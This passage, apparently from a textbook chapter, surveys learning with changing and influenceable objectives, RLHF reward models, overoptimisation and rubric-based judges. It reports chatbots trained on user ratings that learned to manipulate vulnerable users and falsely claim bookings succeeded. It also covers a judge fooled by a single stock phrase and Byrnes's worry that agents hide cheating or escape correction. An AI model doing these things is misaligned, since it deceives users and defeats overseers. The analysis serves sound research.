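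Under the Borda criterion, the best possible guarantee on the learner's loss grows as $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is worse than the rate for ordinary rewards. To estimate how an option does on average against all options, the learner has to choose poor ones in some rounds, and each of those rounds adds to its loss. Even when preferences are constant, the loss over $n$ rounds therefore grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, and repeating the block argument with $n^{2/3}$ gives the $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ rate. With a drift of 0.001 a round, the loss is about 0.18 a round.

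Comparisons don't always make learning slower. Under the Condorcet criterion, Saha and Gupta reached the ordinary $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate in 2022 for a known budget. But their result requires a Condorcet winner in every round, and the three ministers choosing between annexation, partition and withdrawal had none because their majority preferences formed a cycle.

### Learning that never finishes

If the target drifts by 0.001 a round, an agent that stops learning may be completely wrong a thousand rounds later. Abel and colleagues' objection to treating learning as a search for a solution is strongest in cases like this. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. Such an agent's objective is to keep its losses low while the target moves, and its designer judges it by its whole history rather than its final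 policy.

The algorithms above can in theory keep learning forever, but neural networks may not be able to. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of photograph. The network got about 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. It had lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, which is different from forgetting old ones.

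They found the same effect in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk on a floor whose friction changed every two million time steps. A standard algorithm learned to walk well at first, then did worse and worse as the friction kept changing.

Part of the explanation is that some units in the network come to output zero for every input. Training adjusts a unit in proportion to its effect on the error, so a unit that has no effect never changes again. Large weights also contribute, because each update changes them by only a small proportion. Dohare and colleagues address this with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Because only a few units are reset at a time, the network keeps most of what it has learned.

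Other researchers have since found that the problem has several causes. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that addressing only one of them was not always enough, but that normalising each layer's activity while penalising large weights worked well across many tests. In 2025, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that resetting individual weights preserved plasticity better than resetting whole units in small networks and in networks with such normalisation.

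Loss of plasticity therefore looks like a limit of present techniques, and better training methods already reduce it. The $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ limit, by contrast, applies to any learner, including a human, because it follows from how slowly noisy evidence accumulates.

### Change that follows a pattern

The limit holds only in the worst case, however, and an agent may do far better when change is predictable. Suppose one message earns 1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends, and another does the reverse. Rewards change completely twice a week, so the budget grows in proportion to the number of days and the bound guarantees almost nothing. But if a program includes the day of the week in the state, the reward function is constant, so the program soon learns the pattern and loses hardly any reward afterwards.

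Cheung and colleagues note that if the changes follow some random process, the agent could spend its first rounds learning that process and adjust its window accordingly. This fails if the changes can be arbitrary. Changes in political objectives probably fall between these two cases. Governments tend to become more cautious before an election, and publics often tire of long wars, so a program could learn to expect some changes. It would have had much more trouble predicting that China's entry into the Korean War would lead Washington to give up on unifying Korea, since few past cases resembled it.

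A variation budget also counts changes that don't matter. If two messages earn almost the same reward and keep swapping places, the best option changes constantly, but ignoring the swaps loses very little reward. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only *significant* changes, after which every option has at some point become bad enough that sticking with it would lose substantial reward. Their method's Borda guarantee doesn't require knowing the number of such changes in advance.

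All these results assume that adding up rewards from different rounds makes sense. Dynamic regret measures each round against that round's objective and gives a point of reward on Monday the same weight as a point on Friday. So the agent still has a fixed objective, which is to do as well as possible by the current standard. Cheung and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the changes do not depend on what the agent does. This is reasonable if the changes come from the weather, but not if the agent is running a campaign to change voters' minds.

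### When the agent can change the objective

Woodrow Wilson won re-election in 1916 with the slogan "He kept us out of war". In April 1917 he took the United States into the war and set up a Committee on Public Information to build support for it. A program advising him with public approval as its reward could have increased that reward either by recommending policies the public already supported or by changing what the public supported.

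Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP. It extends the ordinary model with a set of *cognitive states*, $\theta$, which cover everything in a person that affects how they judge an outcome, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. An action can change both the outside world and the person:

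$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. If one policy is optimal under all of them, the agent can follow it however the person changes. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which of the person's possible reward functions to judge policies by.

In the main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. He judges the system's actions differently in each state.

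| | Reward for leaving Bob alone | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants the system to show him such content, even if he became a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. *Real-time reward* evaluates each step by Bob's preferences at that step, as in dynamic regret, while *initial reward* evaluates every step by his preferences at the first step. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

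| Horizon | Real-time, leave alone | Real-time, always show | Initial, leave alone | Initial, always show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the system leaves Bob alone if it looks one or two steps ahead. If it looks three or more steps ahead, it does better by turning him into a believer, because a single loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 100 at every later step. The system can learn to manipulate Bob without being told to, because his reactions are part of the environment it learns to predict. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have an objective close to real-time reward.

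Under initial reward, the system always leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it gets a reward of 100 per step for keeping him one. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back, even though he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the reward function periodically may not help, because a believer would again ask for more of the same.

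A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. This assumes that the 100 points for influenced Bob and the 10 for uninfluenced Bob are measured on a common scale. If influenced Bob's enthusiasm counted for 5 points a step instead of 100, converting him would not increase total reward over any horizon. The result depends on how the two versions of Bob's rewards compare, and nobody has a way to measure that.

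### Shorter and longer horizons

Bob's case suggests the simple precaution of making systems look only a step or two ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that the concern about long horizons is general. They consider problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change that the agent can cause. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

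A short horizon has its own dangers. A misleading headline may raise a reader's satisfaction today but destroy their trust for the following month. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose that headline because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Avoiding such *clickbait* was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon also keeps a system from influencing people in useful ways that take time, such as teaching somebody a difficult subject.

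### Eight candidates for the objective

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the reward function used to evaluate each step. They test these on Bob's case and several others. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but has never tried. If the system encouraged him, he would become one and dislike it, losing 10 points a step by his new standards.

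| Objective | Which reward function judges | Result for natural Bob | Result for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
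| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person's at each step, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

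Final reward permits the most influence. Under it, the system converts Bob even when it acts only once, because the conversion is judged by the preferences Bob has afterwards. Derek's case shows that using a person's original wishes doesn't prevent the system from changing those wishes. Derek originally values being a poet so highly that the system should make him one, whatever this does to his later opinions.

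ParetoUD applies Pareto dominance to the different versions of one person. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other dominates. This rules out harm to any version, but often doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

Apart from a well-chosen privileged objective, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone. But they also stop an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana to exercise when she is lying tired on her sofa. She doesn't want the nudge when tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged whenever she is tired. Both objectives treat her as they treat Bob because her problem has the same numbers as his.

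Many people would want a system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But the numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them must treat Diana and Bob alike. The cases differ in facts that the numbers leave out, such as whether the influence works by deception and which state of mind the person would trust on reflection. A designer could add such facts to the model, but would have to decide beforehand which of them matter.

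### Why a larger state does not settle it

Problems with changing goals and remembered roads became ordinary MDPs once the designer added the goals and roads to the state. The designer could likewise add Bob's cognitive state and write one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that a designer who does this either adopts real-time reward implicitly or still has to choose which of Bob's opinions the reward should use. If the reward for showing Bob a conspiracy theory depends on what he thinks at that moment, the designer has chosen real-time reward, with the results in the table. The reward could instead always use natural Bob's opinion, and adding his cognitive state to the MDP gives no reason to prefer either.

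If the state included the whole history, a single reward could represent any such choice, but somebody would still have to make the choice. The convoy's commander had already said which policies were acceptable, but in Bob's case that is still in dispute.

If Bob would give a settled answer after hearing about both lives, he has an objective that just hasn't been written down. But his answer might depend on which Bob the researcher asks, in which case there may be no correct answer to find. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists, though they point out that people help one another acceptably without one. They also suggest extending the model to societies, whose collective preferences change as one person's do. The public of 1916 and the public of 1918 would then correspond to the two Bobs.

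### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots are a practical example of these incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. In each cycle, the chatbot held conversations and received ratings, and training made highly rated replies more likely. There were 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

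In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it high ratings if it supported them. In another, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail, but could not see the error message. Other users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles in all four settings. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling. The adviser left out the risks of a harmful choice, because users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

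The chatbot also learned to distinguish users who would reward harmful support from those who would not. In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded such support, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. A reward maximiser should behave this way, since each group gave its highest ratings to a different treatment. This selective behaviour also makes the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

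Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the therapist, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to replace false claims of success with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

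These experiments had no human users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The therapist and the political chatbot mostly exploited wishes that users already had, which is a flaw in the feedback. Only the adviser gained by changing what users did and how they then felt, which is closer to Bob's case. Conversations in the main tests lasted just one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make the problem worse. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour, so the results do not depend on one model.

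The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, though it says there is little evidence so far on how large the effect will become. One study it cites found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that adapt to each user, but acknowledges that they could slowly shift people's preferences to suit the systems' owners. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would seem to be following the user's wishes throughout.

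### Limits on influence

A designer could also limit influence rather than ban it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. The designer describes the preferences as probabilities over choices, and measures the distance between those that develop with the system and those that would have developed under a *baseline* policy. If somebody would choose long articles over short clips 60 per cent of the time under the baseline and 55 per cent with the system, whether the shift is allowed depends on how tight the cap is. Unlike ParetoUD, the cap can permit influence that some version of the person would object to, so it could allow Diana's trainer a gentle nudge, but it would also allow a slight push towards conspiracy theories.

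The result depends heavily on the baseline. For a teaching program, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the pupil's development with how the pupil would have developed under a human tutor, since a pupil whose interests never change has not learned much. An election has no such obvious standard. If the baseline were silence, the cap would restrict a party's program even while a rival was persuading the same voters. If the baseline were the rival's campaign, each side's efforts would raise the other's limit.

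## Rewards learned from human judgement

The examples of Bob and Derek took each man's reward function as given. In practice, a designer has to infer the reward function from what people say or do. The most common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare examples of an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent is trained to get high scores from the reward model. This method suits a minister who cannot define "a stable settlement" but can say which of two settlements is better.

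Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings, but mostly on much simpler problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

### From comparisons to a reward

In their system, three processes run at the same time. As the agent acts, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by the reward model. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on all the choices so far. As the agent improves, people see new kinds of behaviour and the model learns to score them.

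The reward model gives a number to each step, and a clip's score, $R$, is the sum over its steps. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

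Training adjusts the model to reduce $-\log P$ for the choices people made. If A scores 1 point more than B and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

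A person could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them. The program discarded the "could not compare" answers, so the training data kept no record of which pairs the person was unable to rank. The reward model still gave both clips in those pairs a score.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in most of eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal in most of the games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

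People judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience, and the reward model scored the rest. This makes training on something like AlphaZero's scale possible for tasks with no win condition.

People have to keep comparing clips of the agent's behaviour during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had not learned from the early clips what was wrong with this behaviour.

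Developers later applied RLHF to chatbots. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

### What comparisons leave open

Even with unlimited comparisons, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of human data can and cannot determine about the reward function.

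Perfectly consistent comparisons of outcomes show which outcomes a judge prefers but not by how much, and an agent that faces risks needs to know how much. Suppose a judge always prefers a relief operation that saves ten villages to one that saves five, and one that saves five to one that saves none. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 fit these answers, but so do scores of 10, 9 and 0. If the agent must choose between saving five villages for certain and tossing a coin between saving ten and saving none, the two options are equally good under the first set of scores. Under the second, the certain option is worth 9 and the coin toss only 5.

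A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. Suppose a judge compares neighbouring pairs in a ranking of three operations and picks the better one 73 per cent of the time in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts each operation's score one point above the next. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's errors follow the formula exactly, unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment.

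However, the proof depends on that exact pattern of errors. A judge may hesitate because two outcomes are almost equally good, or because one is unfamiliar or badly described, but the formula treats all hesitation as closeness in value. It gives a gap of 0.41 points for the hundred officials who split sixty to forty over two treaties, whatever caused the split.

The formula cannot represent a cycle, such as the one in the three ministers' votes on the occupied province. The three scores that best fit these votes are equal, so they predict an even split on every pair. Comparing the predictions with the votes would reveal the mismatch, but someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the cabinet was indifferent between the options.

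Some ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless. If judges compare only complete campaigns that start from the same position, their comparisons cannot reveal whether the reward for crossing a river comes at the crossing or at the end. Both versions give every campaign the same total, so the same policies are best under either.

The ambiguity matters more when the agent moves to a new environment, because the comparisons do not cover events that could not occur in the environment where people made them. If judges have seen only exercises without chemical weapons, the reward model's score for using them is extrapolated from other events.

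Learning from a commander's decisions leaves the reward function even less certain than learning from comparisons does. Suppose trucks on a mountain road arrive half the time, and the commander's choices imply that sending one is worth 5 on average. Those choices fit a reward of 10 for an arrival and 0 for a loss, but they also fit a reward of 4 for an arrival and 6 for a loss, which absurdly favours losing the truck. If engineers then repair the road so that 90 per cent of trucks arrive, the first reward function values a trip at 9 and the second at 4.2. Comparisons between trucks that arrived and trucks that did not would have distinguished the two functions.

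### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and a policy trained on it will learn from its errors as well as from what it gets right. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the quality that people care about.

Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

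They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the behaviour had moved from the original model's with the *KL divergence*, $K$, which is larger the more the probabilities of the answers have changed. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed

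$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n score rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

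They trace the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise added to true quality, which means that some answers score high partly because their noise happens to be positive. When the noise varies as much as quality does, only half of each apparent gain is real, but under normal distributions the true score never falls. The fall probably comes from the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

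Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from it, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Retraining the reward model on new labels during policy training should help. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while going from ten to eleven adds less than $0.1\,\beta d$. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes more recent work in which retraining also slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the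 language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues defined the gold model as correct in all their experiments, so they could not measure the effect of people's mistakes. They mention a robot hand, trained on human comparisons, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

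### Newer tests of the curve

How much do extra comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a theoretical limit on the improvement over the original policy. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in quality between answers, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

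$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The agent's task resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement takes many more draws. Either the distance the policy may move or the amount of data limits the result, so it makes sense to let that distance grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested the effect of data by using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varying the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40 per cent over that range. The pattern also held when random errors changed a third of the labels. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

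The theory assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about answers that nobody compared, but a real reward model generalises to them. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy, and no humans took part. The exact formula is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted some of the data about as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse.

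Optimising an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. A reward model that scores every answer three points too high still ranks them correctly, so it does no harm however hard the policy optimises it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example to show that a proxy's being imperfect doesn't determine how quality will change, and cites a 2025 analysis in which quality may also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that optimisation can easily produce.

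Accuracy seems to have declined early in training in *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with a model that answers legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 cases, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

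After 45 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.007, whereas just picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. The two figures may not be measured in comparable ways, but a limit on how far the policy could move would probably have given little protection here. Regular accuracy tests would have caught the decline, but many tasks have no such test.

### Rubrics and model judges

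For mathematics and programming, developers can train language models with a success test that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. To train on essays, medical advice or policy memos, they increasingly use *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular question. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each one. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

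$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A rubric for a memo on a ceasefire might give a weight of 5 for estimating harm to civilians, 3 for naming a body to monitor the truce, and 2 for staying under two pages. A short memo that names the monitors but doesn't estimate harm to civilians earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a success test is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. With more than one criterion, the reward is a weighted sum, so whoever writes the rubric decides how much a memo's brevity can make up for leaving out the harm to civilians.

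The judge may also assess the answer as a whole, often by comparing it with a reference solution. Researchers call a language model used this way a *generative reward model* because it writes out its judgement instead of just producing a score.

In 2025, Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on checklists drawn from each user's instructions. Of the methods compared, only theirs improved results on all five benchmarks, with gains of 4 points on one test of following instructions and 6 on another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining success tests for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. Rubrics can also improve training where a success test exists, by penalising correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

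Model judges can, however, fail in crude ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and a judge with 72 billion parameters consistently rewarded it, even though the judge only had to check the response against a reference solution.

Other failures are subtler. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that an automatic change to a prompt raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures mainly to ambiguous or incomplete criteria, which an answer can satisfy in wording but not in meaning. A common result is a long answer that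 appears to cover everything but has little substance.

Developers can omit a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never optimises exactly the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. Neither remedy changes what the judge can see, so it can still check whether a memo discusses harm to civilians but not whether the memo's plan would harm them.

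### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton start from this limitation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. They object to training on human "prejudgement", where a person rates an action before seeing its effects, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of actions. For example, even an expert's judgement of a cake is grounded only if they have eaten it rather than just read the recipe.

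Many signals can be measured, such as heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels, but no single one covers everything a user may want. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

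The user's satisfaction then adjusts this network. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as optimisation on two levels. In symbols, which they do not give, let $\phi$ be the settings of the reward network, $x_t$ the measured signals, $g$ the user's goal and $U$ the user's feedback:

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t, g)\Big].$$

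On the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the current reward from many steps of experience that need no human labels. On the upper level, occasional human feedback changes which signals determine the reward. If the user gets fitter but is exhausted, the network should give more weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of independent learning. They sketch this approach without testing it in an experiment, and say that others may work too.

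Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, objects that the plan leaves two known problems unsolved. The first is that an agent may earn reward in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results might obtain the questions in advance. User feedback could correct this if the user found out. But an agent that ultimately depends on the user's satisfaction has a reason to hide the cheating, or to influence what satisfies the user.

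The second problem is that an agent chooses between plans using its learned estimates of value, which may be wrong for plans it has never tried. Byrnes gives a human example. Many people refuse an addictive drug although they would find it rewarding, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect rewriting their own reward function to suit their present values. This is admirable in a person, but it would worry a designer who relies on the reward function to control an agent.

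Today, designers deal with both problems by watching the agent and changing the reward when something goes wrong. Byrnes expects this to keep working for systems like current chatbots. But designers might not be able to correct an agent that had copied itself beyond their control or changed its own reward function. The upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme corrects mistakes only after they happen, so it does not protect against irreversible ones.

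One reply is that an agent that cheats is not very useful, so developers will have to solve the problem before they can build highly capable agents. But their solutions may work in every situation they test and still fail in unusual ones. Byrnes himself does not think the problem is impossible to solve, because he believes that human brains also learn from reward, and some people still turn out to have good values.

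His objection is strongest for agents that can act widely and irreversibly. It is weaker against a program that only proposes plans in a simulator, although people may carry out a plan whose flaws they cannot see. War and politics also pose a simpler difficulty, because a measured consequence may not show whether the goal is being met. In Vietnam, American commanders used counts of enemy dead as a sign of progress. Officers exaggerated the counts, and even accurate ones would not have shown whether the South Vietnamese government was becoming more stable. Somebody had to judge that, and in Silver and Sutton's scheme this judgement enters on the upper level.

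### Strategic judgements

In chess, the win condition scores games automatically, ranks all outcomes and keeps the objective constant. A reward model takes over the automatic scoring almost completely. It also ranks all outcomes, even where the judges had no ranking. It keeps the objective constant only between rounds of retraining. The policy exploits the model's errors if the designer never retrains it, but frequent retraining gives the agent a non-stationary objective. Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly because these cope well with a changing reward.

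A reward model trained on one government's judgements scores only that government's success. It does not imply that the enemy's rewards are the opposite. If the designer gives the enemy the same scores with the sign reversed, the program will practise against an enemy that dislikes any peace the government would welcome, although a real enemy may want peace as well. Training a separate reward model for the enemy would require judgements from people who know what the enemy wants.

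Combining comparisons from judges of different parties can hide their disagreement. Suppose 60 judges from one party prefer plan A to plan B 90 per cent of the time, while 40 from another prefer A only 10 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins 58 per cent of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts it 0.32 points ahead, just as it would if every judge preferred A 58 per cent of the time. With 40 judges from the first party and 60 from the second, B would be ahead by the same amount.

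*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, warns that judges' systematic biases can distort the inferred reward when the model does not account for them. Fitting a separate model to each party would at least keep their disagreement visible. But calling one party's answers biased assumes that there is a correct answer. That assumption is reasonable if the parties disagree about whether a plan will work, but much less so if they want different things.

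Real cases are also rare. The Correlates of War project, a historical database, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Gao and colleagues' models learned little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and these wars form 4,465 pairs. But the pairs reuse the same 95 outcomes, so a reward model could easily learn accidental features of those wars. Simulated campaigns would provide more variety. Christiano and colleagues' workers needed a few seconds to compare two clips, whereas an expert might need an hour to compare two campaigns. At that rate, 5,500 comparisons would take one person almost three years of full-time work. Rubrics and model judges would be faster, but a plan could then score well by sounding like good strategy, as the legal answers sounded like good law.

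Judging a strategy well may also take a long time. When Neville Chamberlain returned from Munich in September 1938, crowds cheered the agreement that had given Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939, German troops marched into Prague, and British opinion turned against the policy. A reward model trained on opinions from the first week would have taught a program to make more such agreements. Waiting six months would have given a better label, but only one, and too late to use in that crisis. Judges could instead look at a simulation of what follows each agreement and answer within the hour, but their verdict on Munich would then depend on what the simulator predicted Hitler would do.

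## Acting while unsure what the objective is

A reward model gives each outcome one score, and the agent trained on it treats that score as correct, even if the judges' answers fit several reward functions. An agent could instead keep a probability distribution over the reward functions that fit and use the whole distribution to choose its actions. It then has a reason to be careful, to watch what people do and to ask them questions.

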